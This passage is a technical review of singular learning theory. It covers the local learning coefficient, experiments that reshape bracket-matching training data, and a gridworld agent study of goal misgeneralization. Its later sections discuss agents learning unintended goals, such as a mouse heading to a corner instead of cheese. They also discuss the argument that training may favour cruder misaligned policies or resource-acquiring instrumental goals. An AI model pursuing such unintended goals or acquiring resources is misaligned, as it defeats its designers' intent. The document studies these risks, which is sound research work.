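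The two-weight network described at the beginning has loss w₁²w₂². Both axes have the same LLC, but the origin has a higher multiplicity. The network wanders along the axis it is on until it reaches the origin, where it stops.

Larsson's theorem covers any analytic loss. It groups the zero-loss points by LLC and multiplicity and shows that, on each group, a mathematical description of the process converges to that of a random motion within the group. Inside the region under study, this motion can leave a group only for points with a lower LLC, or with the same LLC and a higher multiplicity. This suggests that a network moves to lower and lower LLCs until it reaches the lowest one it can get to along a continuous zero-loss path.

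The theorem does not establish that whole picture, because Larsson has not proved that the process itself converges or that the motions on the separate sets join into one. The argument also requires uniform noise and a smooth loss, which excludes ordinary batch noise and ReLU networks. It applies most naturally to grokking, where the LLC falls while the training loss stays near zero, but even there only if a path of zero loss connects the memorizing and generalizing solutions. It doesn't apply to moves between solutions with different losses, such as ridge and dMMSE.

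Zhang, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *A Function-Space Approach to the Statistical Mechanics of Learning Dynamics*, follow the function that a network computes instead of its parameters. For squared error, an operator M determines how fast the network corrects its errors in each direction, meaning each pattern of change in its outputs. A second operator, B, measures how quickly the number of suitable parameter settings falls as the function moves in a given direction. Random variation during training adds a term to their free energy:

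(σ²/2) · log det( M⁻¹ + B )

where σ² is the strength of the noise. They prove, under some statistical conditions, that this term is lowest when the network learns fastest in the directions that the most parameter settings can realize. For example, let M have the values 4 and 1, and B the values 0 and 1. Pairing the fast direction with the cheap one gives a determinant of 0.25 × 2 = 0.5, and the opposite pairing gives 1.25 × 1 = 1.25. The first pairing has the lower free energy by 0.46σ².

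This preference disappears when there is no noise. The proof also assumes that noise is equally strong in every direction of function space, which fresh random errors in the training labels can provide. Zhang and colleagues note that ordinary batch noise is different because it depends on the remaining errors and is absent in some directions. Their free energy doesn't use the LLC or the number of data points, so it gives no critical sample size or transition time.

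### Skalse's criticism and the replies

*My Criticism of Singular Learning Theory* (Skalse, 2023) started an online debate, partly about how much SGD differs from sampling the posterior. Skalse, who was also one of Mingard's co-authors, mainly objected that the theory cannot explain why neural networks generalize from limited data, because it describes the limit of infinite data and largely ignores which function each parameter setting computes. This objection would hold even if SGD sampled the posterior perfectly.

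His example was a 15-parameter model of polynomials up to degree four. The more complicated function had the lower LLC, as in Lau and colleagues' lookup-table model. The polynomial model meets the theory's assumptions but would generalize badly. He added that the theory's guarantee for infinite data is not special, since older results already show that a wide class of learners generalizes with enough data.

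In the comments on *My Criticism of Singular Learning Theory*, Murfet agreed with much of this. He thought the theory came close to explaining how a model with too many parameters can generalize at all, but was far from explaining why neural networks in particular generalize on natural data. He conceded that some popular explanations had not clearly separated these two questions. He thought the theory's value lay in studying transitions and emerging structure, and Skalse agreed that it would probably be useful there.

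Other replies defended the LLC. Patrick Foré, a professor at the University of Amsterdam, pointed out that it does depend on how parameters map to predictions, which is why Skalse could build his example. Another commenter suggested why a low LLC might go with simplicity in real networks. If the data come from a network with three hidden neurons and the learner has four, the spare neuron leaves extra directions free, so the LLC is lower than it would be for data that require all four. The unused arrow of the 5-gon lowers the LLC in the same way.

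Vaintrob considered the difference between SGD and posterior sampling more important than Skalse's objections. He said this difference was needed to explain why networks that can learn modular addition sometimes memorize instead. Skalse answered that memorizing solutions also have some posterior weight, and asked whether they appear more often than the theory predicts. Lakkapragada's runs suggest that they do. With 1,124 training pairs, an LLC gap of only 5 would favor the generalizing solution by more than a quadrillion to one, to leading order, but two thirds of the networks had not grokked when training stopped.

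However, the leading-order formula is doubtful at this scale. *SLT is a thermodynamic theory of Bayesian learning* argues that the formula's errors at realistic amounts of data could be enormous, perhaps exponential in the number of parameters. If so, the disagreement could come from the formula instead of from SGD. Sampling the posterior of a small modular addition network directly, as Chen and colleagues did for superposition, would help to show which is responsible.

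### The posterior as a local probe

Much of the later work avoids the question of whether SGD samples the posterior. In *Susceptibilities for Neural Networks Learning from Physical Data*, Hitchcock, Delaney and colleagues (2026) take a network at some point in training, build what they call a local Bayesian model around it, and sample from that model much as the LLC estimator does. The samples show how the loss responds to small changes in the parameters, regardless of what process produced the network.

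Their measure, the susceptibility, is the rate at which an average over these samples changes when the data distribution changes slightly. They applied it to a 15-million-parameter transformer that learned to generate grids of occupied and empty sites in which a connected path of occupied sites always runs from bottom to top. The susceptibilities at sites essential to such a path suggested that the network would learn this rule more easily from sparsely filled grids. Hitchcock and colleagues then retrained the network on data with a larger share of either sparse or dense grids, and it learned the rule faster when more of the grids were sparse.

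This prediction concerned ordinary training and did not require SGD to visit solutions in proportion to their posterior weight, but it was a narrower claim. A local model describes the neighbourhood of a network that training has already reached, so it contains no information about a distant competing solution, the barrier in between or how long crossing it would take.

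## Bracket matching, 2026: changing the data to change which rule is learned

In most of the experiments so far, researchers trained networks and then checked whether the LLC fitted what had happened. Wang and Murfet (2026), in *Patterning*, used the theory in advance. They worked out which training examples should push networks towards one of two rules, changed the training data accordingly, and trained new networks to see whether more of them learned that rule. The task comes from Li, Kaufmann and colleagues (2025), who describe it in *Can Interpretation Predict Behavior on Unseen Data?*

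### Two rules for the same strings

A network reads a string of opening and closing brackets, of even length up to 40, and answers true or false. A string is properly nested if it has equal numbers of opening and closing brackets and if, reading from the left, the closing brackets never outnumber the opening ones. For example, (()()) is nested, but ())( is not, even though it has equal numbers of each, because two of its first three brackets are closing ones.

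The training set has 200,000 different strings. Half are nested and labeled true, and half have unequal numbers of opening and closing brackets and are labeled false. The set contains no strings like `)(`, which have equal numbers but are not nested. A network can therefore answer every training question correctly with either the equal-count rule, which accepts any string with equal numbers of opening and closing brackets, or the nested rule, which also checks their order.

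To see which rule a network had learned, Li and colleagues tested it on 1,000 strings of the kind omitted from training, all of which the equal-count rule accepts and the nested rule rejects. They defined OOD accuracy as the share of these strings that the network rejects, so a network that follows the equal-count rule scores 0% and one that follows the nested rule scores 100%. A higher score doesn't mean the network is more correct, because nothing in the training data makes the nested rule the right answer.

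They trained 270 small transformers, each with between 53,000 and 153,000 parameters, for five passes through the data. The networks had one, two or three layers, two or four attention heads per layer, and one of three strengths of weight decay (0, 0.001 or 0.01). They trained each combination from five sets of starting weights, with three orderings of the data for each set. Every network reached at least 99% accuracy on new strings of the same kind as the training data.

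### What the choice of rule depended on

The number of layers mattered most:

| Layers | Networks | OOD accuracy of exactly 0% | OOD accuracy of at least 90% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 90 | 61 | 0 |
| 2 | 90 | 0 | 15 |
| 3 | 90 | 5 | 13 |

None of the one-layer networks learned the nested rule. With weight decay, they all learned the equal-count rule. Without it, 18 of 30 classified the OOD strings by their first bracket alone, although this shortcut would fail on the training strings. Li and colleagues suspect that the shortcut is left over from early training and that the network suppresses it only on familiar strings. Two-layer networks tended towards the nested rule, and three-layer networks varied widely, with many in between the two rules.

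Weight decay pushed one- and three-layer networks towards the equal-count rule, but two-layer networks towards the nested rule. At the strongest setting, all the two-layer networks learned the nested rule. The number of attention heads had no significant effect. Changing only the random starting weights, or only the random order of the data, could change OOD accuracy by more than 90 percentage points.

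These shares might have changed with longer training. Networks that learned the nested rule often settled on it long after they fit the training strings, much as in grokking. By Li and colleagues' criterion, only 53% of the networks had settled on either rule before training ended.

The reversal between two and three layers is compatible with singular learning theory, because the LLC depends on the architecture, but showing that the theory explains the reversal would require measuring the LLC. The effect of weight decay is harder to reconcile with the theory, because weight decay, treated as a prior, does not change the LLC.

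### Choosing strings by their effect on each solution

Wang and Murfet start from the case where two solutions have equal loss and the posterior favours the one with the lower LLC. If both rules fit the training data perfectly, raising the LLC of the unwanted rule should make that rule less likely. The LLC depends on the data distribution as well as the network, as Lau and colleagues point out, so changing the mix of training strings might raise it.

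To find suitable strings, Wang and Murfet used the susceptibility, the measure of how averages over a local posterior respond to a change in the data. Baker, Wang and colleagues (2025) had developed it in *Structural Inference* to study the parts of a small language model, and described it as a kind of rate of change of the LLC. For a string x and a trained network w*, it is

χₓ = −Cov( L(w) − L(w*), ℓₓ(w) − L(w) )

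where L is the average loss, ℓₓ is the loss on x, and the covariance is taken over parameters sampled around w*. The susceptibility is positive if parameters that do relatively well on x tend to do badly overall. Giving x more weight then draws the samples towards parameters with a higher average loss, which Wang and Murfet interpret as a higher LLC.

They measure this for every string at a nested network and at an equal-count network. The results form a table with two rows, χᴺ and χᴱ, and one column per string. If dh lists the small changes in the strings' weights, the two solutions' responses are χᴺ·dh and χᴱ·dh. To favour the nested solution, dh should make the first response −ε and the second +ε, where ε is a small positive number.

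Many choices of dh achieve this, and the smallest is a combination of the two rows. Let a be the sum of the squares in χᴺ, c the sum of the squares in χᴱ, and b the sum of the products of matching entries. Solving the two equations gives

dh = ε·[ (a + b)·χᴱ − (b + c)·χᴺ ] / (ac − b²)

For example, suppose there are three strings, with χᴺ = (2, 0, 1) and χᴱ = (0, 2, 1). Then a = c = 5 and b = 1, so dh = ε·(−0.5, 0.5, 0). The first string loses weight, the second gains the same amount, and the weight of the third, which affects both solutions equally, is unchanged. Taking the dot product of dh with χᴺ and χᴱ gives −ε for nested and +ε for equal-count, as intended.

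When a = c, the formula simplifies to ε·(χᴱ − χᴺ)/(a − b), so the best change is proportional to the difference between the rows. Wang and Murfet also assume b = 0 at this step, but the result holds without that assumption. If the two solutions respond to the data almost identically, b is close to a, and separating them takes a very large change in the data.

The general method, called "patterning", measures how the data affect something inside a network, then inverts that relationship to find the data that would produce a desired change. Another experiment applied it to a language model with 3 million parameters, targeting the induction circuit, a group of attention heads that continues a sequence the model has seen earlier in the text. Ignoring the loss on tokens tied to this circuit almost entirely prevented the induction heads from forming. Multiplying that loss by two or four made them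 form sooner. This is weak evidence about the LLC, because a network gains almost nothing from a circuit if training ignores the tokens the circuit predicts.

### Reweighting and the exact LLC

The step from susceptibility to LLC has a weakness, because reweighting the training strings can leave the exact LLC unchanged. Suppose a network has exactly zero loss on every possible training string, an idealization of the case that Wang and Murfet consider. If every string keeps some weight, then at any nearby parameter the new average loss lies between two fixed multiples of the old one. The exponent in the volume law, and therefore the LLC, stays the same.

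For example, a model with a single weight w might have an average loss of w² and a loss of 3w² on one string. Counting that string more heavily in the average makes the loss steeper around its minimum. The samples then stay closer to the minimum, so the susceptibility is negative, but the LLC is still 1/2.

Reweighting can still change which solution the posterior favours, because it changes the constant c in the volume law, which could have a large effect at a given sample size. It also changes the *estimated* LLC. Real networks never reach a loss of exactly zero, so the argument applies to them only approximately, but it suggests that any measured change in the LLC reflects a change in the local shape of the loss, and not necessarily in the exponent.

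### Retraining on almost nested and almost equal strings

Wang and Murfet took 30 of Li and colleagues' networks, all with two or three layers, four heads and a weight decay of 0.001, and measured the susceptibilities of 1,024 training strings. They averaged the values for the three networks with the highest OOD accuracy (about 0.91 each) and for the three with the lowest (0.111, 0.001 and 0.000), then looked for strings where the two averages differed widely.

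Strings that mainly affected the nested networks were often nested except for two extra closing brackets at the end, such as (()))). Wang and Murfet call these "almost nested". At the other extreme, they found "almost equal" strings, such as ))()(), in which the numbers of opening and closing brackets differ by two and, reading from left to right, closing brackets are ahead most of the way. Some true strings were about as extreme but had no obvious pattern, so Wang and Murfet set them aside.

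They then replaced randomly chosen false strings with newly generated strings of each kind. For the almost nested data, they replaced 36,600 of the 100,000 false strings with two copies each of 18,300 new ones. For the almost equal data, they report removing 67,100 false strings and adding four copies each of 19,000 new ones, which comes to 76,000. Either this data set grew by about 9,000 strings or one of the figures is wrong. Both changes are much larger than the tiny ones the calculation assumes.

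To check the effect on the LLC, they re-estimated it for 15 of the original three-layer networks on each data set. They also trained 100 new networks on each, using ten sets of starting weights and ten orderings of the data.

| Training data | LLC of nested networks | LLC of equal-count networks | Mean OOD accuracy of new networks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | Starting point | Starting point | 0.310 |
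| Almost nested strings added | Rises substantially | Hardly changes | 0.004 |
| Almost equal strings added | Falls a lot | Falls less | 0.497 |

The almost nested data worked as designed. The estimated LLC rose for the nested networks only, and all 100 new networks learned equal-count.

The almost equal strings lowered the LLC of both rules, although they should have raised that of equal-count. The LLC fell further for nested, so the difference still moved in nested's favour. More of the new networks learned nested, but the shift was smaller than with the almost nested strings. Wang and Murfet suggest that the calculation for tiny changes does not hold for changes this large. They attribute the smaller shift to the original training data, which already contained many almost equal strings. Out of 100,000 random strings, about 3,700 are almost equal and only about 500 are almost nested.

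The estimator may also have contributed to the surprise. A network trained on the original data may not be at a minimum of the loss on the new data, which can make the estimate too low. With Wang and Murfet's setting of nβ = 100, each drop of 0.01 in the average loss along the run lowers the estimate by 1. They also used a strong pull back to the starting point (γ = 500), so a direction with loss a·w² contributes half its true value when a = 2.5, and less when it is shallower. The rise on the almost nested data could therefore mean that existing directions became steeper.

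### Whether the LLC caused the shift

This is stronger evidence than a correlation. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a survey of interpretability research, says that the strongest evidence about how data shape a model's capabilities would come from controlled manipulation of the training data, which Wang and Murfet did. The added strings get the same answer under both rules, so they do not directly favor either rule. The theory predicted the direction of both shifts, and the effect of the almost nested strings was as large as it could be.

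However, changing the data changes the gradients from the first step of training, so the LLC did not vary on its own. The gradients could explain both shifts without a posterior. Both kinds of string have counts that differ by two, the smallest difference possible for unequal counts in a string of even length, so both are as hard as possible for a network that counts. A network that looks for places where closing brackets outnumber opening ones would find almost nested strings harder, because they have such places only at their last two brackets, while almost equal strings usually have many. A half-formed nested rule would therefore make more errors on almost nested strings, and training on them would weaken it. It would do well on almost equal strings, and training on those would strengthen it.

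Other studies also show that training data can determine which rule a network learns. *From Shortcut to Induction Head* (2025) studies a simplified transformer that can reach perfect training accuracy with either a positional shortcut or a method that also works on new sequences. It proves, by analysing the gradients, that the network avoids the shortcut when the training data are diverse enough. In *Transformers Provably Learn Algorithmic Solutions for Graph Connectivity* (2025), giving more weight to graphs within the network's capacity led the network to rely on a general algorithm instead of a heuristic. *Sometimes I am a Tree* (2024) found that the mix of sentence types in the training data determined how likely a language model was to learn a rule based on grammatical structure rather than word order. None of these studies needed the LLC to choose the data.

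Wang and Murfet measured susceptibilities in trained networks, but a network adopts its rule during training. Lee and colleagues found that the influence of one example on another can change sign as a network learns, so a string that counts against the nested rule at the end of training may not have done so earlier, before the network had settled on a rule.

The losses may not have been equal either. The "nested" networks wrongly accepted about 9% of the OOD strings, so they may also have made errors on the added strings. Each mistake adds at least log 2, or 0.69, to the total loss, so one extra mistake per thousand strings would raise the average loss by about 0.0007. Over 200,000 strings, that would raise the free energy by about 139, as much as an LLC gap of 11 would. Reporting each network's loss on the new data, next to its LLC, would show whether the losses were equal.

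The mixed outcomes are also hard to reconcile with the posterior. At n = 200,000, an LLC gap of 1 favours one rule by 200,000 to 1, to leading order. A split of about 70 to 30, roughly what the original mean suggests, would require a gap of about 0.07, unless the constant terms cancelled a larger one. SGD seems to favour one rule much less strongly than the formula implies, even if it favours the same rule.

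Most of the new networks trained on the original data learned equal-count, so if LLCs predict which rule is learned, equal-count should have had the lower LLC before the data was changed. Wang and Murfet plot the LLCs of 15 original networks but discuss only how they changed, and never state which rule had the lower LLC at the start. Without that comparison, the experiment supports a claim about shifts in preference, but not about which rule the networks prefer.

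All 270 of Li and colleagues' networks are public, so they are a good test of the ranking. If the LLC explains the choice of rule, the nested rule should have the lower LLC in two-layer networks, and the equal-count rule should have the lower LLC in most three-layer ones. The LLC should also predict the rule at least as well as simpler measurements. Li and colleagues could often predict the rule from attention patterns on ordinary training strings. Given one network that learned the nested rule and one that didn't, their method ranked the pair correctly 85% of the time, and 73% of the time for combinations of depth and weight decay that it had not been fitted to.

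The missing control is a third set of added strings that changes early training as much as the almost nested strings do but doesn't change the LLC gap. These strings should have bracket counts that differ by two, and should match the almost nested strings in rarity in the original data, number of copies, and loss for half-trained networks. If adding them also stopped networks from learning the nested rule, the LLC would not be needed to explain the result. If OOD accuracy stayed near 0.310, the case for the LLC would be much stronger.

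Such strings may be hard to find, since whatever makes a string difficult for the nested rule probably affects both quantities. It would be easier to change the timing, by adding the almost nested strings for the first pass only and then training on the original data for much longer than five passes. The posterior for the original data does not depend on what the network was trained on earlier, so a lasting shift towards equal-count would have to come from the training path.

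## A gridworld agent, 2026: how far the results reach toward goals

The bracket networks learned one of two rules that fit the training strings equally well. Similarly, when two goals earn the same reward in training, an agent (a network that chooses actions to earn reward) may learn the one its designers did not intend and pursue it competently in new situations. Researchers call this goal misgeneralization.

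A standard example is a mouse searching a grid for cheese. In training, the cheese is always in the top-left corner, so "go to the cheese" and "go to the corner" produce the same moves. Abdel Sadek and colleagues trained networks this way in 2025, and the networks went to the corner even when the cheese was somewhere else. Elliott, Urdshals and colleagues describe this result in *Stagewise Reinforcement Learning and the Geometry of the Regret Landscape*. They note that the main cause suggested in an earlier study of goal misgeneralization, by Langosco and colleagues (2022), was a bias towards simplicity. If that is right and the LLC is the relevant measure of simplicity, the corner goal should have the lower LLC.

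Elliott and colleagues posted their paper in January 2026 and revised it in November. They extended the free energy formula to reinforcement learning, in which an agent learns from rewards, and tested the result in a simplified version of the cheese game.

### Regret in place of loss

The original formula needs a loss and a fixed source of data. Reinforcement learning provides no correct answers to compare the agent's moves with, and those moves determine what data it gets.

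Elliott and colleagues replace the loss with the regret, the gap between the best achievable expected reward and the reward a policy earns. A policy is a rule that gives the probability of each move in each situation. To turn regret into a posterior, they borrow the control theory principle that probability should be proportional to e^(−cost). The posterior weight of a parameter w is its prior probability times e^(−n·Gₙ(w)), where Gₙ(w) is its regret estimated from n recorded episodes.

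Those episodes may come from other policies, such as earlier versions of the same network, so the estimate has to correct for this:

Gₙ(w) = average over episodes of [ qᵥ(τ) / qᵤ(τ) ] · g(τ), with v = w

Here qᵥ(τ) is the probability of episode τ under the policy being assessed, and qᵤ(τ) is its probability under the policy that produced it. The last factor, g(τ), is the best expected reward from that starting position minus the reward the episode earned. An episode counts double if it is twice as likely under the policy being assessed as under the policy that produced it. The environment contributes the same factor to both probabilities, so that factor cancels in their ratio, leaving only the probabilities of the agent's moves.

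With these definitions, Elliott and colleagues prove that

free energy ≈ n·Gₙ(w*) + λ·log n

where λ is now the LLC of the regret. The critical sample size follows as before, with the regret gap in place of the loss gap.

However, rewards have no natural unit. If we multiply every reward by ten, the best policy and all the LLCs stay the same, but the critical value of n / log n falls to a tenth of what it was. The formula can rank policies and predict the order of transitions, but the sample sizes it predicts are meaningful only once we fix the scale of the reward.

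The proof also requires that no episode can earn more than the best expected reward from its starting position. A gamble that gives a reward of 0 or 2 with equal probability breaks this condition, because a lucky episode earns 2 when the expected reward is 1. The condition holds if every move has a predictable result and the network can represent an optimal policy. For policies that are only locally optimal, the theorem also needs a limit on the variance of the estimate, which has to be checked case by case. The two earlier policies in the gridworld are at best locally optimal. A version of the formula that uses the exact regret does not need the variance condition.

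The gridworld network does not quite fit the theorem. The theorem requires a policy that depends analytically on the parameters, and the network's ReLU units break that requirement. The network's last step also gives every move a positive probability, so with finite weights it can approach an optimal policy but never reach one. Elliott and colleagues present the experiment as a test of whether the theory's picture carries over to a realistic agent, not as a direct application of the theorem.

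### Three policies in an 11 × 11 grid

The grid has 121 cells and a wall around it. The mouse moves one cell up, down, left or right, and stays put if it hits the wall. It earns γ^(T−1) for reaching the cheese on move T, where γ is the discount factor. With γ at 0.98, reaching the cheese on the tenth move earns 0.83. The cheese is in the top-left corner in a fraction 1−α of episodes and in a random position in the rest.

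A network with 15 convolutional layers takes the grid as input and chooses each move. Elliott and colleagues trained it with REINFORCE, a simple algorithm that plays a batch of episodes and makes each move more likely in proportion to the discounted reward that followed it. Each run had about 8,100 training steps, with 9,600 parallel games per step. The mouse and cheese can be arranged in only 14,520 ways, so the experimenters could calculate the regret exactly.

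In a typical run, the mouse first learned to go up or left with equal probability, whatever it saw. Next it learned to take a shortest path to the corner, passing through the cheese if the cheese lay on the way. Finally it learned to go straight to the cheese. Regret stayed nearly level during each phase. Between phases, regret dropped quickly and the estimated LLC jumped.

Elliott and colleagues estimated the LLC in 25 networks with α = 0.6 and γ = 0.98. They chose these values because they most often produced both transitions. The regrets in this table are derived from the rules of the game and assume exact versions of the three policies. The highest possible expected reward is 0.86.

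| Policy | Regret | Mean estimated LLC | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Up or left at random | 0.51 | 28.4 | 5.7 |
| To the corner, through the cheese if possible | 0.37 | 126.2 | 47.0 |
| To the cheese | 0 | 328.7 | 85.2 |

The corner policy does badly whenever the cheese is not above or to the left of the mouse, which happens in 71% of episodes where the cheese is placed at random. Elliott and colleagues predicted this order of policies, from simple with high regret to complex with low regret.

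Not every network went through all three phases. In a further set of runs, with 14 or 15 networks at each of 12 settings, networks with γ = 0.99 and α of 0.6 or 0.7 went directly from the up-or-left policy to the cheese policy. With γ = 0.98 and α = 0.7, only some networks skipped the corner policy.

The LLC also fell slowly during the last phase of every run, although the policy and the regret hardly changed. Elliott and colleagues interpret this as SGD finding simpler ways to represent the same policy. Shrinking weights might explain such a fall in grokking, but they cannot explain it here, because the length of the weight vector increased throughout training.

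### What the sampler measured

Elliott and colleagues ran the sampler with nβ = 1,000, so an estimate of 329 means that the sampled policies averaged 0.33 more regret than the trained network. On average, these policies were nearly as bad as the corner policy. As with the regression transformers, the estimate describes a wide neighbourhood of the solution.

Regret also has a maximum, unlike most losses. A policy that earns little reward can lose only a little more, so the estimated learning coefficient for a bad policy cannot be very high. The estimate could therefore rise in steps without any change in complexity. For example, if random changes to the parameters always destroyed the same share of a policy's reward, the estimate would rise in proportion to reward.

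The share of reward lost by the sampled policies rose from about 8% around the up-or-left policy to 26% around the corner policy and 38% around the cheese policy. Elliott and colleagues also tested whether the LLC estimate was just a linear function of the regret, and rejected this (p = 0.0001, 23 runs). The later policies seem more sensitive to changes in the parameters, although the exact estimates are not very reliable.

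The early phases also may not be minima. At the left wall, a mouse that goes up or left at random wastes half its moves. Going up slightly more often there would reduce the regret, so the up-or-left policy is a local minimum only if the network cannot make that small change. Otherwise the policy has no LLC in the strict sense, which may also be true of ridge.

### Comparing the phases with the posterior

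The table allows a stricter test than checking whether the LLC rises. To leading order, the cheese policy overtakes the up-or-left policy at about 5,000 episodes. The corner policy would overtake the up-or-left policy only at about 6,100, when the cheese policy is already ahead of both. The posterior should therefore skip the corner policy, yet this is the setting where networks most reliably stopped in that policy.

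The linearity test supports the same conclusion. The LLC rose more per unit of reward gained in the first transition than in the second, but the corner policy could be favoured at some sample size only if the LLC rose less in the first. This isn't conclusive, because an LLC of about 110 for the corner policy, instead of 126, would meet that condition, and the sampler could easily be wrong by that much.

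The formula does better on which settings lead to skipping. A higher α or γ worsens the corner policy's position relative to the other two, and those are the settings at which networks skipped it. It does worse on timing. For the move from up-or-left to corner, Elliott and colleagues fitted the number of training steps as

−180 + 688·α + 15.1 / (1 − γ)

with an R² of 0.993. By this rule, raising α from 0.4 to 0.6 at γ = 0.98 delays the move by about a sixth. But a higher α widens the regret gap between the two policies, so if the LLC gap stays the same, the posterior should switch about a fifth earlier.

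The predicted and observed episode counts also differ greatly. If each episode counts as one data point, the first training step already supplies more than the 5,000 episodes at which the posterior should favor the cheese policy. The networks took nearly 1,000 steps, or more than nine million episodes, just to leave the up-or-left policy. This gap does not refute the theory, because the unit of reward is arbitrary, but it means that the number of episodes cannot be used directly as n.

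REINFORCE could explain the long plateaus more simply, because it learns only from moves the mouse makes. A mouse that almost always goes up or left rarely finds cheese to its right or below it, so it gets very little signal to change. That would delay the cheese policy whatever that policy's LLC. An experimenter could test this by forcing a small share of random moves and seeing whether the plateaus shorten. Forced moves would also slightly change each policy's regret, so the experimenter would need to recalculate the predicted switch.

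### When two goals earn the same reward

The experiment shows that a simpler, worse policy can come before a more complex, better one. Elliott and colleagues point out that if training had stopped at step 2,000 in their example run, the mouse would have been "misaligned", because it headed for the corner when its designers presumably wanted it to find cheese. But the mouse was still losing reward at that point, and further training corrected it.

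In the original example of goal misgeneralization, by contrast, α = 0 and the corner and cheese policies both have zero regret, so training on those episodes, however long, does not reward switching from one to the other. Under the formula, the posterior then favours whichever policy has the lower LLC. The experiment does not settle this case, which is the one that matters for goal selection.

There is no usable LLC comparison for the equal-reward case, and the closest evidence is in an appendix. Elliott and colleagues took networks trained at other settings and re-estimated their LLCs at α = 0, using only positions with the cheese in the corner. When a network moved from the corner policy to the cheese policy, the estimate often spiked or changed direction, even though both policies have the same regret in these positions. However, the estimates varied much more than before, within and between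 networks. The appendix gives no averages for the two policies and no indication of which had the lower LLC.

The earlier values of 126 and 329 cannot stand in for LLCs measured at α = 0. At α = 0.6, a cheese-seeking network needs precise values for all the parameters that guide it when the cheese is away from the corner. At α = 0, changes to those parameters do not hurt performance if the mouse still reaches the corner, so the LLC of the cheese policy could be much lower. The corner policy's LLC could change too. A direct test would train many networks at α = 0, group them by where the mouse goes when the cheese is away from the corner, and compare their LLCs. To include both goals, the experimenters could start some networks from the cheese policy and continue training them at α = 0.

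The theory makes a more definite prediction when α is small but positive. Suppose one episode in a thousand has the cheese in a random position. The corner policy then has a regret of 0.0006. If the LLC gap were still about 200, the posterior would put more weight on the corner policy until about five million episodes. A designer could therefore include the right examples and still get an agent with the wrong goal, because those examples were too rare.

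### The argument from policies to goals

Pepin Lehalleur, Hoogland and colleagues (2025), in *You Are What You Eat*, had already applied this reasoning to the alignment of advanced AI, meaning the task of ensuring that a system tries to do what a human wants. They imagine developers who write a constitution and thousands of pages of specifications that together make the intended behaviour the single best solution. A cruder heuristic might satisfy most of the specifications with a slightly higher loss and a much lower LLC. With limited data, the posterior would put more probability on the heuristic, even if the specifications were perfect.

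Elliott and colleagues give the version for agents. Any existing guarantees that an AI system is safe usually depend on training getting close to an optimal policy. Let δ be the most regret such a guarantee allows. The posterior can still give more weight to a policy outside that limit if its LLC is lower by more than δ·n/log n. With n = 1,000,000 episodes and δ = 0.001, an LLC that is lower by about 72 is enough.

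They suggest that the same trade-off could favour instrumental convergence, the tendency of many different goals to lead to the same intermediate aims, such as acquiring resources. For an agent that has to act well in many environments, acquiring resources everywhere might be simpler than learning a separate policy for each, even if it earned less reward. No experiment has measured the LLCs involved.

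To get from the toy models to a prediction about which goals an AI system will learn, one has to accept four premises:

- Different goals correspond to distinct solutions, each with its own LLC.
- Researchers can measure those LLCs, and the unwanted goal has the lower one.
- Training tends to select the solution that the posterior favours.
- All of this remains true of large models trained on varied tasks.

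### Goals as distinct solutions

The gridworld results give the first premise some support. The networks spent long periods in a few recognisable policies and moved between them quickly. Elliott and colleagues identified each phase automatically by measuring how far the network's move probabilities were from those of the ideal policy.

This method classifies behaviour, but the theory is about regions of parameter space. At α = 0, a mouse could go to the corner 70% of the time and to the cheese 30% of the time whenever the two are apart, and any such mixture would have zero regret. If a network can change gradually from one goal to the other through these mixtures, the two goals belong to one connected set with no clear border between them. The theory still applies to such a set, since the posterior concentrates where the LLC is lowest, but that point might correspond to a mixture.

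Large models may not have goals in the sense the premise needs. Pepin Lehalleur and colleagues themselves expect the programs inside neural networks to often behave like ensembles of partial programs and heuristics. Many of the bracket networks also ended up between the two rules, even though their task has far fewer possibilities than language.

### Measuring the LLC of a goal

To compare two goals by LLC, researchers need a trained network for each goal. Such networks are easy to get for the mouse. For a goal that developers fear but have not seen, someone would first have to train a model that has it, and that model's LLC might not be typical of models with that goal.

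The LLC is also harder to measure for agents than for ordinary networks, because the sampler has to run new games at every step and the average regret fluctuates more than a supervised loss does. Even for this small network, one estimate took about five hours on a high-end graphics card. At α = 0, where the comparison matters most, the estimates were too noisy to use.

Pepin Lehalleur and colleagues assume in their example that the simple solution is the misaligned one. This is a reasonable worry about human values, which have many exceptions and edge cases, but the theory does not imply it, as the lookup-table example by Lau and colleagues shows. In the gridworld, "always go to the corner" sounds simpler than "find the cheese", but "find the cheese" might be the easier solution for a network built to detect objects in images.

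### Whether training follows the posterior

Elliott and colleagues leave the relationship between the posterior and SGD to future work. Wang and Murfet state in a footnote that this link is a hypothesis rather than a theorem, and they count their own bracket results as further evidence for it.

In the gridworld, regret falls and the LLC rises at each transition, as the Bayesian antecedent hypothesis predicts. As with superposition, this test was fairly easy to pass because training started from bad, simple policies. Based on the leading terms, the posterior should skip the corner policy, so its appearance during training is evidence against a close match between training and the posterior.

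The starting point may matter even more for language models, whose reinforcement learning begins from a network that has already learned a lot. A Bayesian account can include the starting point in the prior, whose influence fades as n grows. Geodesic's *toy models of initialisation effects on rl dynamics* instead describes "rich-get-richer" dynamics, in which tendencies that are common at the start become more common.

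Other recent work on reinforcement learning does not use a posterior. Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (van der Weij et al., 2026) examines why some traits of a model become more common during training and introduces a framework for measuring the separate training pressures behind the change. *Trait Hitchhiking in LLM Post-Training* (Soubki, Tan and Cranmer, 2026) takes a similar approach and arrives at the Price equation from evolutionary biology. In the equation's simplest form, the average of a trait changes in proportion to the trait's covariance with fitness, which is replaced here by reward. A trait can therefore spread because it tends to occur in well-rewarded answers, even if nobody meant to reward it. In language models, the equation's estimates closely tracked the measured changes. These accounts follow a model from its current state, so they can use quantities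 that researchers observe during training, whereas the free energy formula compares finished solutions. If two goals earn equal reward, there is no covariance between goal and reward, so the simple Price equation predicts no direct selection for either goal, while the Bayesian formula favours the one with the lower LLC. *Physics of RL* adds a toy model in which more varied training makes an agent more likely to reason about how to get reward, even if such reasoning is rare at first.

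### From a mouse to a large model

The theorem applies only when an agent cannot earn more than the best expected reward by chance. An AI agent that deals with people, markets or unreliable software will sometimes do so, and Elliott and colleagues say that extending the theory to such environments will require new techniques. Pepin Lehalleur and colleagues raise the broader problem that an agent's behaviour changes the data it learns from, so a theory of how data shape a model must also account for the model's effect on the data.

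They also discuss two objections to the whole programme. The first is that trial and error may be enough, since machine learning has come this far with little theory. They reply that engineers built early steam engines by tinkering but needed thermodynamics to make them safe at higher pressures. The comparison is a fair reason to look for a theory, but it doesn't make this theory more likely to be right. The second objection is that large models may be too complicated to understand in the necessary detail, which they accept is quite plausible.

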